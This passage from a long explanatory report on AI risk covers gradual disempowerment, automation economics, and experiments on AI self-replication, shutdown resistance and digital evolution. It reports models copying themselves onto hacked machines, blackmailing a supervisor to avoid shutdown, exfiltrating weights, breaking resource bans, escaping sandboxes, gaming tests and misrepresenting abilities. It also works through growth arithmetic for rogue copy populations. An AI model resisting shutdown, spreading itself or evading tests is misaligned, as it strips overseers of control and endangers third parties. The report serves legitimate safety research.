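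Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after they have lost real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from medieval bodies that collected revenue the king could use. Today the king has almost no say in how the revenue is used. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the government as an institution, while the president just signed whatever they produced.

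But English kings noticed that they were losing power, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that power can be lost without anyone taking it, since Parliament fought for the power that the kings lost. If an AI fought for power, that would be the more familiar fear of a takeover.

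Even if owners stay in charge, that does not give the public control, as in Bostrom's scenario of collapsing wages. The critics and Kulveit largely agree on this point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that without redistribution, everyone else would find it increasingly difficult to regain influence through hard work.

Voters could respond by taxing the owners. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, as long as officials respect the result. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models how various proposals would affect inequality as AI progresses from a tool to a replacement for human labour in all essential tasks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government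 deciding to pay them again every year.

Kulveit objected that this makes people more dependent on the state, which has to collect the taxes and enforce the property rights. The critic asked why they would be more dependent than today, when savings and wages also rely on the state's protection. A possible answer, based on the argument about usefulness, is that a government that confiscated its citizens' savings today would risk losing their work and willingness to fight, whereas a fully automated state would risk much less. This is why *Position* recommends that governments tax AI use soon, while they still have a reason to care what citizens think.

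### Whether competition would still serve consumers

Competition has often been good for consumers, because companies have to offer something better or cheaper to win their custom. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model in which it backfires. Firms in the model replace workers with AI, and the workers they lay off buy less. A firm that automates a job keeps all of the savings, but the lost sales fall on every firm in the industry. Between the extremes of no automation and full automation, the share of jobs that each firm automates is:

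*when firms compete: (s − ℓ/N) / k*

*when firms act together to maximise their profits: (s − ℓ) / k*

Here *s* is the saving per automated job, ℓ is the spending the industry loses per job, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on to more difficult tasks.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an AI costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70 a day. Laid-off workers replace 30 percent of their lost wages, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's goods, so each lost job costs the industry $35 a day in sales. If *k* is $100, ten competing firms will each automate 66.5 percent of their jobs, although all ten would earn more if they stopped at 35 percent. Every firm can foresee this, but each still earns more by automating that much, whatever the others do.

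A monopolist would stop automating at 35 percent, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. By this measure one firm is better than ten, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several rival superintelligences would be safer than one. A universal basic income would help the workers but wouldn't change the firms' incentives. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six policies, and only a tax on automation, which would be $31.50 per job in this example, fully solved the problem.

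The model supports Critch's claim that rivals can all foresee a bad outcome and still move towards it, even without a misaligned AI. But it measures lost profits and wages rather than loss of control, and owners who earn less than they could have are still in charge. It also assumes that firms need human customers. In Critch's economy, where automated companies sell mostly to each other, layoffs would hardly reduce their sales, so even a monopolist would have less reason to limit them.

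People can lose influence even while goods are cheap. In Critch's story, people are very well supplied as consumers during the same years that they lose the ability to change what the companies do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have usually organised and fought back. They may do so before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

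This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline in human influence. Rivalry makes resistance harder, though, because a country that refuses to replace people with AI may fall behind one that does. Timing also matters if Kulveit is right that institutions serve people because they need them. Workers can pressure an employer by striking while it still needs them, but not after it has replaced them.

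## Are rival groups building systems that copy, protect and improve themselves?

An AI system that can copy itself may never try to, or may do so only because someone told it to or because its developers wanted a product that spreads. The evidence is strongest for the ability itself. By May 2026, researchers had watched AI agents, acting on instruction, break into other computers and install working language models there. There is less evidence that systems do such things unprompted, and it is harder to interpret.

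### Copying on instruction

As late as December 2024, developers were reporting that their leading models could not copy themselves, or even complete some of the main steps. That month Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems could already do so, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). In a larger test the following year, they reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70 percent of its trials, though the researchers had given it direct access to the destination computer.

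RepliBench, a set of tests that Sid Black and colleagues published in 2025, splits self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, acquiring the model's weights (its parameters), installing them on new machines, and staying there. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries. That is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds on 7 percent of tries meets it. RepliBench also tests the parts separately, so it can't show whether a model would complete all four in a row.

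Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told AI agents to break into another computer and install a language model there, along with the software that turns a model into an agent (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
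|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only nine months after Opus 4, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But the researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents an open-weight model to install instead of copying themselves, because those agents' own weights stay on their companies' servers. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves in the strict sense.

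The targets were easy. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. Refusals also made a large difference, as the last column shows. GPT-5.4 declined the task more than half the time. Refusals offer some protection, but they were inconsistent, and anyone with an open-weight model can train them away.

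The copies could repeat the process. In one run, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it.

In an October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies and called the case for autonomous replication "speculative", but their search ended in August 2025 and so did not cover Palisade's test. They based the rating on only two of the studies, the 2025 Fudan paper and RepliBench, which they read as weak evidence for the ability and weak evidence against it. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the odds that the ability exists. Palisade's results largely settle whether a model can complete every step in a laboratory, but not how it would do against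 defended machines.

### Copying without an instruction

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can replicate themselves, and their success rate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. According to Air and colleagues, the institute saw no system try to replicate spontaneously in that time.

Whether a model tries to copy itself elsewhere can depend heavily on its situation. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model tried to send its own weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

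Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a more ordinary trigger, a job in which copying would be useful. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an online service and told them to keep it available, but did not tell them to copy anything. An automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service to free up computers.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, gives the full results. Of 21 models and settings, 18 launched at least one new instance. Only seven ever set up a separate installation beyond the reach of the automatic process, the step that would have kept the service running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70 percent of its trials. Many of the others kept adding instances, sometimes in large numbers, to the installation that was being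 cut back.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as replication under survival pressure, but the goal of keeping the service running came from the operator. A human engineer would probably have added instances too. A new instance was also not always a copy of the model, because the closed models kept running in their companies' data centres. The test does show poor judgement about how many instances to add. Claude Sonnet 4 launched more than it needed in nine trials out of ten, although it had never done so in an easier test where the service was only busy.

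A variant of the easier test checks more directly for a survival drive. The researchers forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources, and in some trials also told them that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. OpenAI's o4-mini launched instances in nine of ten trials without the ban, two with the ban, and three with both the ban and the threat. Zhang and colleagues see a "concerning tendency" to disregard limits when self-preservation is at stake, but the count with the threat was only one trial higher than with the ban alone.

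Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban every time, even when its survival was threatened. Qwen3-32B broke it in nine trials out of ten, with or without a threat. The results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 breaking it every time, which contradicts the paper's description of the Claude models as fully compliant. Either way, the models that broke the ban most often did so just as often when their survival was not at stake, which looks more like excessive eagerness to finish the job than self-preservation.

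### Resisting shutdown

The early evidence on self-protection came from questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger one for avoiding shutdown. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may have little to do with how it behaves.

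In 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude 4 could infer from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in similar scenarios. Uuk and colleagues count the results as weak evidence of self-preservation, because the model could keep pursuing its goal only by taking harmful action. Some models also reasoned about the good of the company rather than their own.

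In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines what may be the most thorough test so far of whether AI models resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

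The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 fell to 2 percent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Some versions of the instruction apparently had very little effect, since *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports resistance as high as 97 percent in models explicitly ordered not to interfere.

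Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when a model that cared about its own survival should have resisted most.

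Thorstad adds that the experiment covered only one task, that nothing in it could cause serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The last point holds only when the models were told to accept shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten, and few people who give an agent a task think to include it.

Confusion about instructions is a good explanation of these results, but it doesn't conflict with Omohundro's argument, which applies whenever a system has a task that shutdown would interrupt. Encouragingly, a clear instruction was usually enough to stop the models, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have ignored it.

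A newer test, in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), looks for a subtler bias by asking a model whether to replace one piece of software with another. In some trials the model is cast as the software in use, and in others as its possible replacement. *Existential Indifference* explains that the test detects a bias if the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, then dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. The model may be role-playing, though, arguing for its assigned side as a student in a debate would.

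Potter and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model might act to preserve another model. Hendrycks predicts that copies in one lineage would favour each other. If that included preserving each other, a group of systems could be hard to shut down even if each member accepted its own shutdown.

Resistance varies considerably between companies' models. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) takes this as a sign that resistance comes from particular training choices and is not inherent in language models. If so, a careful developer can avoid it, though its rivals may not.

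OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a passing score, not to survive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of them sacrificed their own runs to gather information that might help the others cheat. A capable system can therefore escape containment even if it has no drive to survive.

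### Self-improvement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, on tasks that mostly involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

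The horizon is also growing faster. METR's estimate of its doubling time fell from about seven months in 2025 to about four months in January 2026 and about 3.6 months by November. At the latest rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at the 2025 rate. If that trend held, the horizon would rise from 27 hours to nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, tasks that resemble the work of building AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Its share of the code is easier to measure than its share of the research, but a laboratory could leave nearly all its programming to AI while people still chose which experiments to run and which model to release.

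The models in a company's lineage already help to build their successors, and the company wants them to. This is self-improvement within the breeder scenario, with the company, as breeder, relying more and more on its models. A large model can't yet improve itself without a company behind it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes small models that can evolve, but says that reproducing by teaching its own offspring remains technically and economically out of reach for a large model.

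Some agents also change themselves after release, though more modestly. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents, which can edit the file containing their core instructions, read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents running on weaker models didn't change the file, but those on stronger models, especially MiniMax-M2.1, rewrote it in response to what they read unless they had started with strict safety instructions.

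When Liu and colleagues gave the rewritten file to agents running on four models, all four became a little harder to trick with hidden commands. But posts about safety and attacks were unusually common on Moltbook, so the agents may just have absorbed what was there. Doing the same on a forum full of advice about avoiding supervision could have made them worse.

### What builders have reason to want

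No company or army in these experiments was deliberately giving a product a survival drive or the ability to spread. The leading laboratories have treated self-copying as a hazard, though less strictly than they used to. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. A 2024 version demoted it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from the triggers for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. A model that can copy itself therefore faces fewer obstacles to release, though these changes don't mean that either company wants such systems.

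Ordinary commercial aims lead companies partway towards building systems that copy, protect and improve themselves. A service on one computer that works 99 percent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. With two independent copies, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, and with three, all are down for about half a minute. Any business that loses money during an outage will therefore want spare copies.

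It has no such reason to want hundreds of copies. The third copy saves less than an hour of downtime a year, and each one costs money to run. A sensible operator would also limit the number of copies. The risk comes when the operator lets an agent decide how many to make and says only that the service must stay up, which is how the Shanghai researchers worded their instructions.

Demand for agents that work unattended for days also favors systems that protect themselves. Customers don't want an agent that gives up whenever a program crashes or a connection drops, so developers train agents to persist. An agent trained this way may not distinguish well between a crash it should work around and a shutdown it should accept. Air and colleagues point out that leading laboratories are training models for autonomy and long-term goals, the conditions under which Omohundro and others expected self-preservation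 to appear.

A military drone that keeps working through jamming has to act without new orders. But commanders also need to be able to call off an attack, so the drone can't ignore every signal. If the enemy captures it, the army may want it to erase its own software. Armies therefore want drones that resist enemy interference but obey their own side, and it is hard to build one that can always tell enemy interference from genuine orders. An army also gains little from a drone that copies its own software unless it has more drones to put the copies in.

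People who attack computer networks have the clearest reason to want AI systems that copy themselves and resist removal. Criminals have released self-spreading programs for decades, and a program is worth more to them if it survives the victim's attempts to remove it. Air and colleagues think that criminals and government-aligned groups would both have uses for an AI version, such as collecting intelligence or evading sanctions. Such a group could start with a published model, so it wouldn't need a leading laboratory to cooperate or even know about it.

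### How a rogue population could grow

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) treats AI agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct danger. The most important resource is computing power, which agents could rent or steal.

An agent that rents has to earn its keep. If every copy spends all its income on computing power for itself and for new copies, the population multiplies each day by

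*(daily income per copy ÷ daily cost of running a copy) × share of copies that survive the day*

Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or about $36 a day. Suppose each copy earns $45 a day, honestly or not, and the authorities stop 10 percent of the copies daily. The population then grows by 12.5 percent a day, and one copy becomes a thousand in about two months. If the authorities stop 25 percent a day, the population shrinks. It would also stop growing if the copies began to compete for the same work or the same victims, because each would earn less.

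An agent that steals computing power doesn't need an income, but it has to break into new machines faster than people clean up the old ones. In Palisade's experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, the first generation of copies succeeded in about 9 percent of their attempts to produce another. At that rate, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one successor, which would take less than half a day if each attempt took an hour. The next generation refused most of its instructions and succeeded only 1.4 percent of the time, counting refusals as failures. A copy from that generation would need about 70 attempts, or three days. Both times are shorter than the ten days companies typically take to notice an intruder.

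These calculations assume a steady supply of suitable computers to attack, which is probably their weakest assumption. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive processors, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is likely to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether an agent could find them.

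When METR published its account, leading developers were still reporting that their models could not copy themselves. Models that anyone can download can now copy themselves onto weakly defended machines, so a rogue population would no longer have to start with a model stolen from a laboratory. Smaller models have also improved enough to run on a single processor, so they could use a wider range of machines. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real security weaknesses and escaped its sandbox, though it didn't copy itself.

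Copying a large model means moving a lot of data and then running processors hard, which leaves traces that can help defenders detect it. But companies that work with AI do the same things every day, and the copies in Palisade's tests were set up in different ways, so there was no single pattern to look for. Once copies are running in several countries under different owners, there is no single way to shut them all down. A model would not need a survival drive to start copying itself, since a criminal could give it the same instruction that Palisade's researchers did.

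## What selection does to programs that copy themselves

If AI systems began copying themselves outside human control, later generations would descend from whichever copies spread best. Nobody has seen this happen with capable AI, but since around 1990 researchers have run small versions of it inside simulated computers, where short programs copy themselves, sometimes with mistakes, and compete for memory and processing time.

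### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first systems in which programs evolved by natural selection. He started with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. The simulated computer sometimes made mistakes in copying, and it removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

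A shorter program takes less time to copy, so programs shrank. The smallest needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

Some programs, called parasites, became shorter by exploiting others. They lost almost half their code, including instructions they needed for copying, and ran a neighbour's instructions instead. Ray explains in *parasites* (1996) that they could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only half as much to copy. Hosts then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, took processing time from the parasites. Some groups of programs ran each other's code to their mutual benefit, and cheats exploited those groups.

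Ray hadn't designed any of this, and the programs had no goals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim, in an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, that selfish replication "reliably" leads to cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems, and Tierra supports that claim. But parasitism was easy in Tierra because any program could run the code in another program's memory. Ordinary computers don't give outside programs that access, so an AI system would have to break in or persuade someone to let it in.

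### Programs that hid from a test

Inspired by Tierra, researchers at Caltech created Avida in 1993, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. Its programs occupy a grid, and a program that performs certain calculations runs faster and so copies itself sooner.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how such programs cope with frequent mutations when they aren't also getting faster, so he tried to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, tested the mutant in isolation, and deleted it if it was faster. The programs' speed stayed constant for a while, as planned, and then began to rise.

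The test always used the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment, so programs could no longer tell the two environments apart, but their copying speed still rose. Programs now performed the calculations that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

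A program faced the test only when a mutation occurred, but extra speed helped it every time it copied itself. If the survivors leave 1.5 copies for each copy that a slow program leaves, they make up for losing half their number within two generations, since 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speed along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

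Boudry and Friederich knew of no good reason to expect deception to build up over generations while people selected against it. Ofria's experiment provides one. The test deleted fast programs unless they happened to look slow, so it selected for looking slow, even though the programs didn't understand the test. The solution is encouraging because Ofria only had to keep measuring the programs where they actually ran, without needing to understand their code. That is much easier in a simulation, where the scientist can see every program, than on the internet.

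Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so this one doesn't show how often evolution defeats a test. In another story, researchers were evolving programs to match correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which the scoring system gave perfect marks to it and all its competitors.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

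Programs in Tierra and Avida are tiny compared with a language model. Hintze, who got small language models to evolve, compares five ways in which a language model might reproduce:

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file of weights | Exactly the same weights | None | Replicates but can't evolve |
| Write a program that trains a new model | The program's text | Errors in writing out the text | Small models evolve |
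| Copy the weights with random changes | The altered weights | The random changes | Populations die out, stop changing, or improve a little and stall |
| Teach a new model | The program's text and some knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | The text survives well, the knowledge poorly |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the training text | Not tested |

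Exact copies of a model's weights are identical, so selection cannot favor one copy's weights over another's. Two different models that both copied themselves could still compete, and one might replace the other. But once the winner had filled the available machines, copying alone would produce no new variants. The Qwen models that spread from computer to computer in Palisade's tests could have kept spreading indefinitely without their weights evolving.

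Hintze therefore studied models that had to rebuild themselves. The cycle works like this:

1. A sealed environment, which Hintze calls the box, prompts the model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a string of text.
2. The box runs the string as a program, which writes a second program for training a new model.
3. The second program trains the new model on the string until it has more or less memorised it.
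4. The box prompts the new model, which writes out the string again.

The string is both the instructions for building the offspring and the text the offspring learns to repeat. A language model chooses each character partly at random, so it occasionally writes a wrong one, and these mistakes are the mutations.

The simplest version had about 1.2 million parameters and a string of 1,791 characters. Hintze followed it for three generations of 20 offspring, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 had mutations, all of them lethal. One mutation, for example, garbled the new model's file name, so the box couldn't find the file. Nearly any change to a program with so little spare text will break it.

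Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake.

To see whether selection could improve a model, Hintze built a deliberately poor copier whose settings could change slightly without breaking the program. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. In a population of 100 that competed for computing power, the figure rose to 92 percent in 16 generations. The improvement came from two mutations, one that made the model slightly larger and one that made it learn faster.

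In an earlier run that rewarded only speed, a mutant that barely trained its model reproduced so quickly that it took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring couldn't reproduce at all, and the population died out in the next generation.

Traits that did not affect reproduction decayed. One lineage carried 100 general-knowledge facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 steps, mutations had damaged 26 of them, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them. In 107 steps, another lineage evolved to play a simple game perfectly, while parts of its copying program deteriorated. An AI lineage that copied itself imperfectly might lose its safety training in the same way if nothing selected for that training, even if nothing selected against it.

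### How evolution can stop itself

Selection also acts on the mutation rate. A program that copies itself accurately has more working offspring in the short run, even if its descendants adapt less well. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this in Avida in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. Populations did best over thousands of generations with about 4.6 mutations per program per generation, but when the rate itself could evolve, it fell far below that. Programs that never mutated also competed directly against otherwise identical programs with the best long-term rate, and drove them extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 trials.

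Hintze found that language models could evolve a mutation rate of zero. Each model in the experiments wrote a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out as the damage accumulated, but 12 survived because they stopped changing. In all 12, nearly every working model had independently evolved to write two extra characters that turned the line for altering the weights into a comment, so the computer skipped it. Their offspring had no harmful mutations, so they took over. When Hintze repeated the experiment with a rule that prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 populations died out.

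A lineage of AI systems that copied their own weights might therefore stop evolving even if no human intervened. It could still spread and keep any dangerous trait it already had. But selection doesn't always push mutation rates too low. In simpler environments where programs could improve by small steps, Clune and colleagues saw rates evolve close to the value that was best in the long term.

A larger model might reproduce with some variation by teaching a new one, but this takes a lot of computation. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, generate text to train a new model. Training on 2 billion tokens, or word fragments, took about two days on a rented professional processor. The new model could write out, almost perfectly, the string for building its own offspring. But on standard tests, its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's,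 and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better-trained offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A company with a hundred such cards could do it in about 16 days, so the computing time needed to copy a model this small is mainly an obstacle for hobbyists. But Qwen3-0.6B is too small to write the string unaided, so Hintze had to train it to. The smallest model that succeeded unaided was 45 times larger. Teaching a model of that size would take far more computing time, so Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models for now.

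Copying the weights and training the copy further would avoid most of this drawback and preserve much more of the parent's knowledge. Companies do something similar when they build a new model from an old one. It is therefore probably the most important of the five methods for rival AI systems, but Hintze tested only the other four.

### When a language model writes the changes

A language model can also rewrite a program deliberately. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. The model wrote new warriors and modified old ones. In each round, an automated search looked for a warrior that could beat the winners of all earlier rounds. Warriors scored points for staying alive, and more when fewer opponents were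 left.

Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7 percent of human-written ones on average. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the specialists could beat or tie with 96 percent of these opponents, but the average specialist could beat or tie with only 28 percent. Warriors that evolved against a growing list of past winners became better against opponents they had not faced before.

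Separate runs also produced warriors that behaved more and more alike, even though their code remained different. Boudry expects that rival breeders with different goals are less likely to converge on a single type of AI. The Core War results count slightly against this, since competition itself may push rivals towards similar behaviour. But the effect was weak, and every run used the same language model and scoring rule, whereas rival companies and armies would not share these.

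The most successful warriors ran many processes at once, so an opponent had to stop all of them. Selection had produced protection against being shut down, although no warrior could foresee a shutdown. But the researchers had rewarded survival, so this doesn't show that such protection would evolve without that reward.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show how a market can select for something nobody wants. They gave 20 AI agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit per token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude created a replacement by rewriting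 the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the Claude model that rewrote the instructions had access to the market's rules.

At first the agents were right 37 percent of the time and used about 310 tokens each, so the average agent lost a little over 200 units per round in either market. To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens in the second. By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94 percent in the first market and fallen to 10 percent in the second, where the surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy drifted up to 67 percent, so Claude's habits as a rewriter don't explain the fall. With only ten runs, the rise could have been chance.

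Accuracy collapsed because Claude is bad at long arithmetic when it doesn't write out its working, and writing it out cost money. This weakens Cowen's argument that people will copy the AI systems that please them. Customers may well breed accurate agents if they check the answers, but they may breed useless ones if they look only at the price.

The experiment also shows that copying weights exactly doesn't always stop evolution. Every agent had identical weights, yet the population evolved through changes in the agents' instructions. An AI agent that copied its weights perfectly but rewrote its own instructions, memories or tools would have the same source of variation.

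### Stealing and cooperation

Competition doesn't always favour parasites. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, started with 16,384 short programs of random code. Programs met in pairs, shared their memory and used energy for every instruction they ran. Some evolved the ability to copy themselves. Programs could also evolve to steal energy from a partner, though a fifth of what they took was lost. Stealing stayed rare even when programs met partners at random and couldn't remember past encounters. When the researchers made stealing easier to evolve, programs that stole averaged between 8 and 31 percent of the population, depending on how much they took at a time.

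The researchers used a simpler model to examine why. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each when they meet, and two stealers lose 0.5 each. When a stealer meets a cooperator, the stealer gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. If a program's energy after the meeting determines its chance of copying itself, stealers take over. If its energy before the meeting determines that chance, the payoffs are the same but stealing brings no immediate advantage, and cooperators take over.

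For AI systems, this suggests that it matters how quickly a gain leads to more copies. A company that copies whichever trading agent earned the most today may be selecting for theft. If it looked at several years of results, it would be more likely to notice the damage.

Jha and colleagues call a program "cooperative" if it doesn't steal energy, even though it still reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. Cooperation also depended on how energy was distributed and which programs could interact. When some programs received much more energy than others, populations with random partners collapsed into simpler, low-energy programs, while those that interacted only with their neighbours did not. AI systems on the internet would have very unequal computing power and could interact with partners anywhere, which is closer to the conditions that led to collapse.

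Language models also start with habits from their training. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game for ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those based on GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. These agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more work.

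An agent's situation can change its behaviour even without evolution. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of actions when agents had to compete to survive, but there were none when all the agents survived and competed for mates. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so their behaviour came from training. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated world reproduced without being told to, and suggests that they have "intrinsic reproductive drives". A simpler explanation is that the models learned from human writing, which is full of living things that reproduce.

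### From small programs to rival AI systems

Most variation among large AI systems currently comes from people who train new models or give existing ones new instructions. Random copying errors would probably matter little. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who imitate more successful users, copying both their choice of model and the attitude they tell it to adopt. Selection then acts on AI systems even though none of them copies itself. AI systems are also becoming a source of variation as they help build their successors and edit their own instructions.

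Experiments with small programs reveal little about systems that understand how they are being selected. Ofria's programs needed many mutations to get past the test, but a capable AI might work out what a test measures and pass it on the first attempt. It might also prevent its copies from changing in order to protect its goal, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Its future would then depend more on its plans than on natural selection.

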